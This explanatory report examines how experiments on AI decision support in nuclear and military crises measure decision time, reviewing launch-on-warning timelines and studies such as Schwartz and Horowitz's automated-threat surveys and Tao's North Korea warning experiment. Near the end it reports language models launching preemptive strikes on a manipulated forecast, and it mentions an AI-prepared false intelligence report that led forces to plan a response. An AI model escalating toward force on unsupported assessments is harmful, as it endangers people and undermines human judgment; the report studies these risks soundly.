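# How experiments on AI-aided crisis decisions measure decision time and time pressure

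## Decision time in a nuclear warning and in an experiment

In the study of nuclear crises, decision time is the time a leader has to weigh a response to an attack or to the warning of one. It may run to days, but the case that worries people most allows only minutes. An AI decision-support system, which is software that assesses a situation or recommends an action while a person makes the decision, might distinguish a real attack from a false alarm faster than human analysts can. Some analysts expect this to give leaders more time to think, and others expect it to leave them less. Researchers have begun to study how people make crisis decisions with such software, using questionnaires, wargames, simulations and military trials. How much these studies can help settle the disagreement depends on how they limited or measured decision time.

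### The launch-on-warning timeline

Launch on warning means firing missiles after sensors have reported an attack and before the incoming warheads land. American writers also call it launch under attack. Missiles in fixed silos cannot move, so a government that waits may lose them. In a 1968 history that the National Security Archive (2019) published, the Strategic Air Command treated launch on warning as the best military response to Soviet submarine missiles that might hit the silos. In the United States, only the president can give the order. Knight-Boyle (2025), in *All the King's Weapons*, traces this "sole authority" to a 1948 National Security Council decision and notes that the Pentagon reaffirmed it in 2024.

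A missile fired from Russian territory takes around 30 minutes to reach the United States, and one from a submarine nearer the coast might take half that, according to the Congressional Research Service. Detecting the launch, assessing it and deciding how to respond must all happen within that time. Infrared satellites and ground radars detect the launch. Analysts then judge whether the attack is real, which requires confirmation from two independent sensors that work on different physical principles. The early-warning team in Colorado has three minutes to decide, Welna (2017) reported for public radio.

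If the alarm is not dismissed, a conference call connects the president with the defense secretary, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and other commanders. Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman launch officer who became a scholar at Princeton, described the steps that follow. The briefing on the options may shrink to 30 seconds in some high-threat situations, according to *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority* (Blair, 2018). The president chooses an option and gives an identifying code, which takes a few seconds. The Pentagon needs a couple of minutes to format and send the order, and the underground crews need a little more than one minute to complete their checklist. As many as 400 missiles could leave their silos within five minutes of the president's order. A 1975 RAND report, also in the National Security Archive collection, put the time from the president's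 decision until the missiles reach high altitude at about seven minutes.

The president's share is whatever these stages leave over:

*time available = flight time − (detection + assessment + conferencing + execution)*

Published estimates of how long a president would have to decide whether to launch after a nuclear warning range from two or three minutes to about 12. The Congressional Research Service cites analysts who estimate less than 10 minutes. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit, subtracts the time needed to launch from a total of 30 minutes. Launching takes two minutes for land-based missiles and 12 for submarines, which leaves 28 or 18 minutes for all the earlier steps, and the president gets at most 12 of those. Blair wrote of six minutes or less. *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?*, by the nonproliferation scholar Jeffrey Lewis, gives the president two or three minutes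 at best.

Subtracting the stage times quoted above (three minutes for assessment, half a minute for the briefing and five minutes for execution) from a 30-minute flight leaves 21.5 minutes, far more than any of these estimates. The estimates presumably include delays for which nobody gives a precise figure, such as waiting for a second sensor or getting people onto the call. Blair reported that in real incidents over the previous decade, notification often failed to reach key advisers in time. For a submarine missile with a 15-minute flight, the same subtraction leaves 6.5 minutes, close to Blair's six.

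The sum also describes only one of several cases. The fullest public treatment is *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment* (Chambers, Warden and colleagues, 2019). The Institute for Defense Analyses, a federally funded research center, produced it after Congress asked for a study of ways to give the president more time. Chambers and colleagues distinguish "highly constrained" windows of minutes from "constrained" ones of hours or a few days. Of the extreme circumstances they examine, they consider a massive surprise attack the least likely and a regional war in which an adversary has already used a nuclear weapon the most likely. In such a war, the president would feel pressure to respond soon but would have no fixed deadline. They also dispute the assumption that the stages of a decision happen one after another. In their account, a president and advisers alternate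 between working out what is happening and what to do, so some deliberation takes place during the minutes that the sum subtracts.

A president also does not have to decide before time runs out. A Carter administration critique of launch under attack, also released by the National Security Archive, accepted that a president could decide within a few minutes but objected to a policy that required it. Critics of prompt launch make a similar argument today, that a president who could not launch quickly would have to wait for better information. According to the Congressional Research Service summary, defenders reply that the president can already choose to wait and that having both options strengthens deterrence.

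### Whether AI would lengthen the window or compress it

Chambers and colleagues make the clearest claim that better tools free up time, though they were not writing about AI. They had in mind a display that would let a president grasp a crisis more quickly, "thereby freeing up decision time" for deliberation. Such a tool was already in development under the Air Force. They also concluded that even perfect detection of a large attack would add only seconds or minutes, because missile flight time limits the time available. They drew on 33 interviews with serving and former officials and other experts, a workshop and two tabletop exercises, and acknowledged that many of their conclusions were subjective.

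Rana Agahi (2026) updates the argument in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, written for the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. Agahi expects AI to process satellite, radar and intelligence data faster than analysts can in a crisis. It could also help them rule out false missile tracks, using an object's speed, shape and altitude, and notice when a faulty sensor has caused the alarm. Catching sensor faults could matter more than saving minutes, because a false alarm that the warning crew rejects never reaches the president. In 1979 a test scenario loaded into the American warning system simulated a Soviet attack, and in 1980 a defective computer chip made the system display another. Staff caught both errors before they reached the president.

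Agahi also warns that software may lack the political and military context needed to judge whether a launch is a genuine threat, and that officials may rely on it too heavily. Robert Peters (2026), in *AI in the nuclear fight?*, also sees a use for AI in understanding how a conflict might escalate, but insists that the decision to use nuclear weapons must stay with people. The disagreement over time is therefore about advice to a human decision-maker, and people on both sides want to keep a human in that role.

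On the other side, Slovic and Lin (2026) argue in *AI doesn’t need ‘superintelligence’ or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, an article for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, that warnings, images and interpretations can now arrive faster than people can digest them. Accurate AI would not solve this problem. In their hypothetical exercise, the AI correctly detects mobile missile launchers on the move, and a worried official supplies the alarming interpretation. They also list faster escalation spirals among the dangers. A leader in such a spiral might get each assessment sooner and still have less time before having to respond to the next event.

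Part of the pressure could come from the adversary. Edward Geist, a RAND researcher whose views the World Economic Forum (2018) published, worried about machine surveillance good enough to convince a rival that it could lose its forces in a first strike. The rival would then scramble to restore the balance. If it chose weapons that arrive sooner or that sensors detect later, the shorter time between detection and impact would cancel out the minutes saved in assessment. Chambers and colleagues made a similar point about advanced cruise missiles and high-speed maneuvering weapons, which existing sensors are poorly placed to track, though they did not attribute these weapons to AI.

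A leader's own side can add to the time pressure. Blair used "jamming" to mean the way the launch procedure pushes a president to authorize retaliation quickly, with everyone down the chain expecting a prompt yes. He was describing a system of people and checklists and offered no evidence about AI. A confident machine assessment delivered early might raise the same expectation sooner, but that is an extrapolation from his account.

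The leader or the staff may also accept the machine's answer early and stop looking. A possible example comes from the 2026 war with Iran. Lillis and Cohen (2026), in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, describe how American forces began planning a response after a false report, prepared with AI, that a Chinese ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons program. Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reports that critics at a Washington hearing that September warned that AI targeting may outrun human checking. The ship episode shows that a false report drafted with AI's help can lead forces to start planning a response, but not that anyone thought for less time than they would have over a false report written by hand.

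Much of this disagreement arises because the two sides have different quantities in mind. Those who expect AI to lengthen the window are mostly talking about how soon a leader can start deciding, while those who expect AI to shorten it are talking about what adversaries do next, how rushed the leader feels and how soon the leader stops. Both could be right about the same crisis. To take an example with invented numbers, suppose AI cuts the assessment of an attack from six minutes to two and doesn't change the other stages.

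| Minutes (all invented) | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Missile flight | 30 | 30 |
| Detection | 2 | 2 |
| Assessment | 6 | 2 |
| Conferencing | 4 | 4 |
| Execution | 6 | 6 |
| **Time available** | **12** | **16** |
| **Time the leader uses** | **10** | **5** |
| Time left unused | 2 | 11 |

The leader now has a third more time to decide but uses half as much as before. An engineer who timed only the warning system would report success, while a psychologist who timed only the leader would report that AI had cut deliberation short. The psychologist might be wrong too, because the leader could have spent six of the original ten minutes puzzling over a confusing map and only four weighing the options.

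The example turns out differently for a submarine-launched missile with a 15-minute flight. Without AI, the stages take 18 minutes in total, so the president cannot launch before impact and has nothing to decide until afterwards. With AI, they take 14 minutes, which leaves the president one minute to decide. By this arithmetic, AI adds decision time. Critics of prompt launch would call this a loss, because the president now faces a rushed choice instead of having to wait.

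### Four meanings of decision time

*Time available* is the interval between when a person can start deciding and when a decision becomes useless. It depends on physics and procedure in a missile attack, while in an experiment the researcher sets it by imposing a deadline or choosing when the simulated threat arrives.

*Time used*, which psychologists usually call response time, is how long the person takes before committing to a decision. It is the easiest of the four to collect because a computer can log it to the millisecond. Time used doesn't always reflect the time available. A person given a generous deadline may still decide quickly, and a person who answers well before a tight deadline may not have needed more time.

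*Felt time pressure* is how rushed a person says they were. Two people given the same six minutes can report very different amounts of it. Knight-Boyle lists the "immense time and psychological pressure" on presidents among the standing objections to sole authority, and a faster assessment need not relieve that pressure. A president who hears after two minutes that the attack is real might feel more hurried than one who spends six minutes hoping it is a mistake. Experimenters have to ask participants how rushed they felt, usually with a rating scale after the task.

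*Deliberation* is the weighing of evidence and options during the time used. It is the real subject of the dispute, but a clock does not measure it directly. A person may spend five minutes carefully comparing three courses of action, or may spend them feeling dread.

Chambers and colleagues described relief of time pressure as a means to better decisions, with no value in itself, and proposed several ways to achieve it. Better warning of an attack gives a president more time. Rehearsed advisers and a clear briefing help the president use the available time better. Forces that can survive a first strike reduce the perceived need to decide quickly, so they might lower felt pressure without changing any deadline. An AI system could improve warning but have no effect on the president's use of time or perceived need to decide quickly, or make them worse.

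### Time as an outcome and time as a treatment

An experimenter changes one thing, the treatment, and measures another, the outcome. Decision time can be either, and the two resulting questions are easy to confuse.

One kind of experiment tests whether AI changes how long people deliberate. Some participants get an AI assessment of the threat, others get the same facts without it, and the researcher compares how long each group takes. This comparison bears directly on the dispute over whether AI lengthens or compresses decision time, or at least on the part that concerns the person deciding.

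Other experiments test whether a short deadline changes how people use AI. The deadline is the treatment, and the outcome is usually reliance, meaning how far a person's final decision follows the AI's advice, whether right or wrong. A narrower outcome is automation bias, which is following the advice when the available evidence shows it to be wrong. If people with one minute followed bad advice more often than people with ten, that would be troubling for a president with only a few minutes to decide. But it wouldn't show whether AI leaves a president with one minute or ten, or whether a president with ten minutes would use them.

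A researcher can study both questions at once by using at least four groups, one for each combination of AI or no AI with a long or short deadline. The researcher can then look for an interaction, which means that the effect of one factor depends on the other. Suppose AI shortened decisions by four minutes under the long deadline and by ten seconds under the short one. AI and the deadline would interact, and quoting a single average effect of AI would be misleading.

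All of this requires a varied time limit, meaning two or more deadlines that the experimenter assigns and can compare. Many designs instead have a fixed time limit, with the same deadline or pace for everybody. In one virtual-reality launch simulation, for example, every player has 15 minutes. A fixed limit can make a scenario realistic, but researchers can't estimate its effect because everyone in the study decided under it. If the limit is tight, it can also hide how AI affects the time people take, because those who would have taken four minutes and those who would have taken nine all stop at three.

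Whichever question a researcher asks, the comparison depends on how participants are assigned to groups. With random assignment, participants get the AI or the short deadline by chance. Cautious people, fast readers and technology enthusiasts then tend to spread evenly across the groups, so a difference too large to be plausibly due to chance is evidence that the treatment caused it. If participants chose whether to consult the AI, those in a hurry might choose it more often, and the researcher could not tell whether the AI had made them faster.

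In a between-participants comparison, each person experiences one condition, and the researcher compares different people. In a within-participants comparison, each person experiences several conditions and serves as their own baseline, so the study needs fewer people to detect an effect of the same size. The two designs can give different results. Slovic and Lin describe a survey experiment (a questionnaire in which randomly chosen groups read different versions of a scenario) with nearly 3,000 American adults, about a hypothetical war with Iran. Each participant first saw one nuclear option for ending the war. Support was 31.6 percent when the strike would kill 100,000 civilians and 27.6 percent when it would kill 2 million, a small gap for a twentyfold difference in deaths. When the same people later saw both strikes side by side, support for the larger one fell to 5.1 percent, while support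 for using one or the other rose to 40 percent.

The first pair of figures measures how people react to one option alone, and the second pair measures how they choose from a menu, which is closer to the choice a president would face. Neither is the "true" level of support. Deadlines raise the same difficulty. Someone who has already worked through a crisis with a ten-minute deadline has had practice before starting the two-minute version, and may seem calmer than a newcomer would. Researchers can vary the order of the deadlines from person to person, which spreads the benefit of practice evenly across them but does not remove it.

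## Survey experiments that set no clock, and how common they are

Whether most experiments on AI-aided crisis decisions leave time out depends partly on how the studies are counted. The count here includes a study if people or AI models respond to a crisis or a possible use of force, AI is already at work in the scenario, and the researchers compare two or more conditions. The AI may give advice, control a weapon or make the decision itself. Each study gets one of five codes for how it handles time: no clock, fixed limit, varied limit, response time reported, or "not stated" if its published summaries don't mention timing. "Not stated" is separate from "no clock" because an abstract that doesn't mention a time limit is weak evidence that the study had none.

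Eight studies meet the rule. They came from an ordinary search, not a systematic review, and no published review seems to have sorted such experiments by how they handle time. The field is also small. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026) describe the evidence on how militaries actually interact with AI as limited. In their experiment, West Point cadets and members of the public identified aircraft against a clock, with advice from either an AI or a human analyst.

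Three of the others are surveys. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Delegating Destruction*, presented British adults and members of parliament with a Russian nuclear threat that a computer would carry out. Horowitz and Lin-Greenberg (2022), in *Algorithms and Influence*, studied how American national security experts react to AI on their own side and on a rival's. Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, measured what makes senior American officers trust military AI.

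The other four vary more. Schneier (2026), in *AI for Military Support*, quotes an abstract describing two experiments in which Israeli military personnel used a replica of a real targeting aid. Christopher Whyte ran two crisis simulations that compared no AI, AI as an adviser and AI in charge, according to the VCU Wilder School, where he teaches. *Algorithmic Stability*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, describes wargames that put experienced national security staff into a crisis between nuclear powers. Kenneth Payne used AI models as the players in simulated nuclear crises, which King's College London describes in *Artificial intelligence under nuclear pressure*.

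| Study | Who responds | What the AI does | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schwartz and Horowitz | 800 and about 1,060 UK adults; 117 MPs | Controls an adversary's nuclear launch | No clock |
| Lushenko | Officers at two US war colleges | Serves in a range of military roles | No clock |
| Horowitz and Lin-Greenberg | US national security experts | Analyzes intelligence; operates a rival's weapon | Not stated |
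| Israeli targeting experiments (Schneier) | 2,015 military personnel | Recommends targets | Not stated |
| Whyte's simulations (VCU Wilder School) | Military and policy professionals | Advises or takes charge | Not stated |
| Wargames (CSIS) | Players with at least 10 years' experience | Supports rival states in a crisis | Not stated |
| Kahn and colleagues | 236 cadets; 702 members of the public | Identifies aircraft | Varied limit |
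| Payne's simulations (King's College London) | AI models | Plays the leaders | Varied limit |

Of the eight studies, two set no time limit, two varied the limit and four are unclear. None is known to have used a single fixed limit or to have reported how long people took to decide. The claim that most such experiments don't vary time is right if none of the four unclear studies varied the limit, but wrong if all four did, since six of the eight would then have varied it. It seems more likely that none did, because researchers who vary something usually mention it in the abstract, but the count alone can't establish this.

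### How the boundary changes the count

Only two of the eight studies put human participants in nuclear scenarios, the setting closest to the dispute over launch decisions. Schwartz and Horowitz set no clock, and the CSIS wargames are among the unclear cases, so neither study is known to have varied the time limit. The AI in the Schwartz and Horowitz scenario also belongs to the adversary and advises nobody, unlike a machine that assesses a radar track for a president.

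Widening the count to every military decision made by people adds five studies, including the first in the count to vary the time limit. In its aircraft task, participants had either ten or seven seconds for each image. But the images also differed in how much was hidden, and Kahn and colleagues report no separate effect for the shorter limit. They describe the time limit as one of the ways they made the task harder and more uncertain. None of the three human studies whose handling of time is known reported how a deadline affected people.

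The count also depends on what is treated as one study. The public sample in the cadet study came from an earlier survey of 9,000 adults in nine countries, in which Horowitz and Kahn used an identical task. Listing that survey separately would raise the number of studies that varied the time limit from two to three without adding a new design. Counting experiments instead of publications would raise the number without a clock, because Schwartz and Horowitz ran three of them.

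Including civilian tasks would change the count most, because researchers have often varied deadlines for people using automated advice in ordinary laboratory tasks. The rule excludes those tasks, since nobody in them decides whether to use force. Payne's study is the only one in the table in which AI models play alone. Its two conditions differ only in whether there was a deadline, according to *Did Kenneth Payne's nuclear AI study fuel a credibility crisis for Anthropic?*, an article on Substack. That makes it the cleanest comparison of deadlines among the eight studies, although no humans made decisions in it.

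Some relevant work falls just outside the set of survey experiments on AI-aided crisis decisions. *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026) reports survey experiments, begun in 2019, on how people choose among nuclear strikes with different wartime outcomes, but AI plays no part in the choice. *How AI Might Affect Decisionmaking in a National Security Crisis* (Chivvis and Kavanagh, 2024) draws on a crisis workshop with no comparison group. Participants who were offered an AI assistant wanted to know more about it before relying on it. Asking those questions takes time, so AI can slow a decision in a way that a questionnaire would not detect.

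Including Lushenko's study could also be questioned, because its officers rated how much they trusted various systems and made no decision about a crisis. A rule that required an actual choice would exclude it. That would leave one study known to have no clock and two known to have varied it, too few to support a statement about "most" studies.

### Automated nuclear threats

Schwartz and Horowitz wanted to know whether a nuclear threat becomes more believable when a computer will carry it out. Their reasoning starts from the game of chicken, in which two drivers race toward each other and the first to swerve loses. If one driver throws the steering wheel out of the window, the other can see that the first can no longer swerve. A leader who threatens a nuclear-armed opponent may well be bluffing, since carrying out the threat would invite destruction in return. A machine programmed to launch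 would launch regardless, so letting it decide might make the threat more convincing.

The scenario takes place in 2030. Russia has invaded Estonia, a NATO member, and Vladimir Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in the UK and other European countries if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces in Estonia. Some respondents read that Putin would make the final decision. Others read that Russia's AI would launch automatically if its early-warning systems detected a NATO missile launch or the deployment of strike aircraft. All respondents then estimated the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO attacked with missiles or strike aircraft, and said how strongly they would support such an attack.

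*Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025), an earlier version of the work, describes the procedure more fully. All respondents first read a vaguer warning that did not mention nuclear weapons and answered the questions. They then read one of the two explicit threats and answered again. After the vague warning, 35 percent of the first sample thought Russian nuclear use more likely than not. After an explicit threat of either kind, 56 percent did.

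Schwartz and Horowitz recruited that first sample, 800 British adults, in September 2023. Automation raised the perceived chance of nuclear use by about 12 percentage points and the perceived risk of an accidental launch by more than 13. It also raised the share who strongly opposed crossing Putin's line from 10.9 to 20 percent, but between 42 and 47 percent supported crossing it, whichever threat they had read.

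Some wording in the first study may have exaggerated the contrast. The automated version included a sentence stating that a computer, not Putin, would make the final decision, although a real system might include an override. In February 2024 Schwartz and Horowitz removed that sentence and its counterpart and repeated the experiment with about 1,060 people. Automation still made the threat more credible, but its effect on support for crossing the line was no longer statistically significant.

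The third study, in October 2024, surveyed 117 members of parliament. Because the sample was small, Schwartz and Horowitz showed each MP both threats, in random order. The MPs were about nine points less likely to support crossing the line when the threat was automated. Yet they put the chance of nuclear use at about 39 percent in both cases, whereas the public had found the automated threat more believable. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have been less sure of their estimate when a machine was in charge, or may have thought an automated threat would be easier to cite when explaining a retreat to voters.

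Both versions of the threat promise that Russia will respond "immediately" and "at the first sign" of NATO action, so those words cannot account for the difference between the groups. The automation might still have made some readers think of lost time, because nobody could pause between the alarm and the launch. Schwartz and Horowitz list this among the dangers of such systems in their review of the debate, since a computer may act too fast for people to notice its mistake. The heightened fear of accidents may come partly from that thought and partly from distrust of software, and the design cannot separate the two.

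The respondents faced no time pressure of their own either. Schwartz and Horowitz call the situation a "time-critical crisis", but they describe no time limit for respondents and report no response times in the main text. Such data may exist, because online survey software usually records each person's total time and can record the time spent on each page if the researcher adds a timer. The study's replication files are public, so another researcher could check them.

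Page timings from this experiment would need adjusting for text length, though. In the first study, the passage that distinguishes the automated threat is 82 words long, and its non-automated counterpart is 30. At a typical reading speed of about 240 words a minute, the extra 52 words take 13 seconds to read. A researcher who compared the raw times might mistake this extra reading time for longer deliberation caused by automation.

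### Experts' reactions to machine analysis

Horowitz and Lin-Greenberg came closer to the situation of a leader who receives a machine's assessment, in two survey experiments with American national security experts. In the first, the experts were less likely to take military action when AI had analyzed the intelligence than when people had. In the second, a rival's weapon accidentally killed American troops, and the experts thought retaliation more deserved if the weapon was AI-enabled than if only human operators were involved.

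The two results have different implications for a crisis, since experts were more hesitant to use force when their own side used AI but less forgiving when the other side did. A Cato Institute summary of a talk by Lin-Greenberg presents both as cases of people interpreting actions or information differently when they know a machine was behind them.

The first result concerns which option experts chose, and it would be just as interesting if they had all taken the same time to answer. It doesn't show that AI would give leaders more time. A leader who hesitates to act on a machine's analysis might wait for more information, but being less willing to act is different from taking longer to decide. An expert could dismiss the AI's analysis in five seconds and decline to strike, or study it for ten minutes and then order the attack. Horowitz and Lin-Greenberg mention neither a time limit nor response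 times in their abstract.

It is harder to guess whether the hesitation would persist under a short deadline. People in a hurry might fall back on their existing suspicion of machines, which would strengthen the effect. Or they might accept the machine's analysis because they lack the time to question it, which would weaken or reverse the effect. Both accounts are plausible, and an experiment with no time limit gives no reason to prefer either.

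### What war-college officers trust

Lushenko's survey is a conjoint experiment, in which each respondent rates a series of profiles whose features vary at random, and the researcher works out how much each feature contributes to the ratings. In October 2023 Lushenko gave the survey to senior officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, the group from which the armed forces draw their generals and admirals. Most of them were between 36 and 55 years old.

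The officers read about a large war in which the US Army adopts a new AI-enabled technology against an opponent of similar strength. They rated their trust in the technology on a five-point scale, which Lushenko converted to run from 0 to 1. Each officer rated nine profiles, and nine features varied from one profile to the next:

- the platform, on the ground, in the air or in space
- the purpose, such as strikes or intelligence collection
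- precision
- the degree of autonomy
- civilian casualties
- the number of friendly soldiers saved
- the contribution to the mission
- regulation
- which other countries had adopted the technology

Civilian deaths affected officers' trust the most, with average trust falling to 0.47 for systems that caused the most casualties. Trust averaged 0.70 at the highest level of precision and 0.59 at the lowest. It averaged 0.68 for systems that shared control with a person and 0.59 for fully autonomous ones. Officers trusted AI more under international regulation than under none, but their trust did not depend on whether the system flew or drove, or whether China had it too. Full autonomy lowered trust further when the system's job was to carry out strikes.

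None of the nine features is speed. The officers were not told how fast a system worked or whether it left a commander more or less time, although saving time is one of the main reasons armed forces give for buying such systems. The survey therefore cannot show whether officers would trade some precision for a faster answer, as a commander under attack might well have to. Adding speed as a tenth feature would have been enough to test this without a clock.

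The only timing data Lushenko collected were completion times, which served as a rough check on whether respondents were paying attention, with limits of one and ten minutes. Lushenko also tested consistency by showing everyone the same extra profile before and after the main nine, and 87 percent of the answers agreed. With 11 profiles in all, someone who took the full ten minutes averaged less than 55 seconds on each, even if the other questions took no time, and someone who finished in one minute averaged about five. Nobody had asked the officers to hurry, but they answered quickly compared with the pace of a staff meeting.

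Those totals can't show how long an officer considered any particular system, and Lushenko does not use them that way. Lushenko also acknowledges that the survey does not reproduce the stresses of a crisis, such as anxiety and lack of sleep.

Earlier articles by Lushenko cover the same ground for a wider audience. *Trust but verify* (Lushenko, 2024) mainly reports that officers question the merits of teaming people with machines. According to the headline of another article, which Lushenko published in November 2023, American officers may approve the use of military AI even when they distrust it. If officers will approve a system they distrust, then a trust rating is an uncertain guide to reliance. A deadline might widen the gap between trust and reliance, because an officer who distrusts a system but has no time to check its answer must either accept it or go without.

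### Urgency in the text and urgency on the clock

Researchers who want a sense of crisis in a questionnaire can write a deadline into the scenario. A typical line might be that missiles will land in six minutes. This limits the imaginary president's time but not the respondent's, who can still reread the scenario or take a break before deciding.

The sentence may still affect respondents who take the role seriously. They might feel rushed, answer sooner, or choose what they think a rushed president ought to choose. That last response is a judgment about how to behave in an emergency, which a person can make slowly and calmly. A real deadline, by contrast, can stop respondents from reading all the evidence, cut short their comparison of the options, or make them commit to an answer they would have revised. Most worries about machine advice in a nuclear crisis concern these effects of a real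 deadline, where a leader runs out of time to look for an error in the machine's assessment that they would otherwise have spotted.

Scenarios that describe urgency also tend to include other information that could affect the decision. In one scenario from *Conflict scenarios may increase cooperation estimates*, advisers "urgently approach" the respondent with news that a Chinese AI has begun to improve itself. China intends to give it control of military systems "within days or weeks". The advisers expect no more reliable intelligence in time, accuse China of trying to delay a response, and unanimously recommend an immediate strike. A respondent who authorizes the strike may be reacting to the unanimous advice or the evidence of Chinese deception more than to the short time.

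The remedy, which survey researchers call information equivalence, is to write versions of a scenario that lead readers to the same beliefs about everything except the feature under study. Schwartz and Horowitz fixed the outcome of the war in Ukraine, the strength of the Russian forces and the identity of the Russian leader, so that respondents wouldn't fill in those details differently for the two threats. It would be hard to do the same for a sentence about time, because a reader who learns that only minutes remain may infer that the attack is large, that diplomacy has failed, or that the military is confident in the warning. Any of these inferences could raise support for retaliation even if haste itself had no effect.

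An imposed deadline avoids most of this, because two groups can read the same words and differ only in how long they have. But reading uses up part of the time limit. Suppose a scenario is 480 words long and takes two minutes to read. A three-minute limit then leaves one minute for thought, and a slow reader may have none. If the version with AI includes another 120 words describing the machine's assessment, it takes 30 seconds longer to read and leaves only half a minute for thought. The researcher might then report that AI advice makes people careless under pressure, when the real cause was the longer text. Starting the clock only after the respondent has finished reading would help, as would giving the group without AI a human analyst's report of the same length.

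A researcher could compare the two kinds of urgency with four groups. Half the respondents would read that minutes remain and half that days remain, and each half would be split between a short and a long real deadline. Response times in the two long-deadline groups would show whether reading that minutes remain is enough to make people decide sooner. Asking respondents at the end how rushed they felt would show whether it makes them feel pressure even if they don't decide faster.

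### The case for leaving the clock out

The researchers who ran these surveys were mostly studying something other than time. Schwartz and Horowitz wanted to know whether automation makes a threat more credible, and a British voter or MP would form a view on that over days of news coverage and debate. Their scenario involved deciding whether NATO should use missiles and aircraft to defend Estonia. That decision would not normally come with a countdown, and neither would a decision about retaliation after an accident. A tight deadline would have made either experiment less realistic.

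An untimed survey may also fit the more likely nuclear crises better than a timed one. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* notes that leaders may have days or weeks to deliberate unless they are deciding whether to launch on warning. Chambers and colleagues ranked a massive surprise attack as the least likely of their extreme cases.

A clock can also add noise. If some respondents run out of time to read the scenario, they answer with only a partial understanding of it, which makes the difference between groups harder to detect. Respondents who dislike the timer may quit the survey, and they may differ from those who stay. This is a serious risk with members of parliament or senior officers, who are hard to recruit.

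Varying the deadline costs statistical precision as well. The first Schwartz and Horowitz study had 800 people in two groups of about 400. If σ is the standard deviation of the answers, the standard error of the difference between the two groups is

*√(σ²/400 + σ²/400) ≈ 0.07σ*

Adding a short and a long deadline would split the same people into four groups of 200. The interaction is the effect of automation under the short deadline minus its effect under the long one, so it involves all four groups, and its standard error is

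*√(4 × σ²/200) ≈ 0.14σ*

The uncertainty is twice as large for the interaction as for the original effect, so Schwartz and Horowitz would have needed four times as many people, or 3,200, to measure it as precisely. Showing each person several versions reduces the number needed, but no method would give a precise estimate with 117 MPs divided among four conditions.

The researchers had good reasons for these choices, but the choices limit how far others can apply the results. A finding about the source of advice may hold at any speed, in which case the lack of a time limit doesn't matter. But anyone who cites the experts' caution toward AI analysis as reassurance about a launch decision is assuming that the caution would persist with six minutes left, which Horowitz and Lin-Greenberg did not test. The Israeli targeting experiments have a similar limit. In the abstract that Schneier quotes,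 the researchers report that personnel tended to distrust the algorithm, especially when a strike threatened high collateral damage, and that explanations of its recommendations led to more thoughtful evaluation. Explanations take time to read, so a short deadline might remove that benefit.

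## Experiments with one fixed time limit

Some researchers who study AI advice give participants a single fixed time limit, as in an undergraduate thesis on nuclear warning and a naval strategy game. A simulation of drone strikes limited how long people could look at the evidence but not how long they could think about it. The West Point aircraft task nominally had two limits, but its main comparison probably used only one.

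The thesis, the game and the drone simulation all meet the rule for counting experiments on AI-aided crisis decisions, so the count rises from eight to eleven. Two of the eleven had a fixed time limit, three set no limit on the decision, two varied the limit, and four don't make clear how they handled time. The claim that most such experiments don't vary time is now correct unless all four unclear experiments varied it.

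### A nuclear warning in 105 seconds

In *AI-nuclear integration*, Tao asked 113 people to judge five imaginary crises between the United States and North Korea. Each crisis came with 25 early-warning indicators, some reassuring and some alarming. Participants estimated the chance that North Korea would launch a nuclear attack and then decided whether to strike first. They had one minute and 45 seconds for each scenario.

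One group worked from the indicators alone. Two other groups also saw a risk assessment that they believed came from a language model trained on military data, although Tao had manipulated it. After each of the first four scenarios, participants learned whether North Korea had launched, so they could judge their own forecasts and the AI's. The AI was roughly right all four times for one AI group, but for the other it failed once, rating a calm situation as highly dangerous.

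In the fifth scenario, which was the test, the indicators did not look threatening, but the AI estimated a 67 percent chance of a North Korean launch and recommended a preemptive strike. Of the people whose AI had been reliable, 31.4 percent launched the strike, compared with 8.8 percent of those without AI and 9.1 percent of those who had seen the AI fail.

These percentages fit only one division of the 113 people: 11 launches among 35, 3 among 34 and 4 among 44. The gap of about 23 points between the reliable AI and no AI therefore amounts to eight more launches, and its 95 percent confidence interval is roughly 5 to 41 points. There is probably an effect, but its size is very uncertain. Tao calls it automation bias, and the label fits in that the visible evidence pointed away from an attack. But no group received the same assessment from a human analyst, and Tao acknowledges that people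 might have followed that just as readily.

The 105-second limit allowed 4.2 seconds for each of the 25 indicators if participants spent no time on the AI's assessment or the decision. How tight that was depends on the length of the indicators. A calm one could be as short as "no abnormalities", while an alarming one, about a sudden near-silence in North Korean communications, runs to 18 words. At 240 words a minute, reading 25 indicators of 18 words would take 112 seconds, more than the limit, while reading 25 two-word indicators would take about 12 seconds. The main result came only from the test scenario, where the data looked calm, so participants may have had time to spare.

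The groups with AI also had more to read in the same time, which might have led them to skim the indicators and rely on the AI's forecast. But the group that had seen the AI fail had the same kind of extra text and the same deadline, and it launched about as often as people with no AI. The extra reading therefore can't explain the result by itself, and trust built up over four correct forecasts is a better explanation.

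It is unknown whether more time would have shrunk the gap. Across the study, people tended to launch once their own estimate of the danger passed about 61 percent. Copying the AI's 67 percent was the fastest way to produce an estimate, and it put people above that threshold. With five minutes, some of the 11 people who launched might have gone back through the indicators and seen how little evidence supported the warning. Or they may have already seen that and sided with the AI anyway because of its record, in which case extra minutes would change little. Extra time could even widen the gap if people spent it imagining the consequences of ignoring a correct warning.

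Tao thinks the time pressure and stress of a real crisis might increase automation bias, but the enormous stakes might make people more careful. The participants may also not behave like the officials who would handle a real warning, since 68 percent reported no significant relevant expertise and, as Tao notes, only 9 percent had a military affiliation.

One result suggests that the effect doesn't require a tight deadline. Tao gave the same survey to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, two language models that are now long out of date, running each model ten times in each condition. With the reliable AI, GPT-3.5 launched in 90 percent of runs and GPT-4 in 40 percent. Neither launched in the test scenario without it. Haste can't explain these launches, because a language model doesn't run short of time while reading 25 lines of text. This is weak evidence about people, though, because a model may follow advice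 for unrelated reasons.

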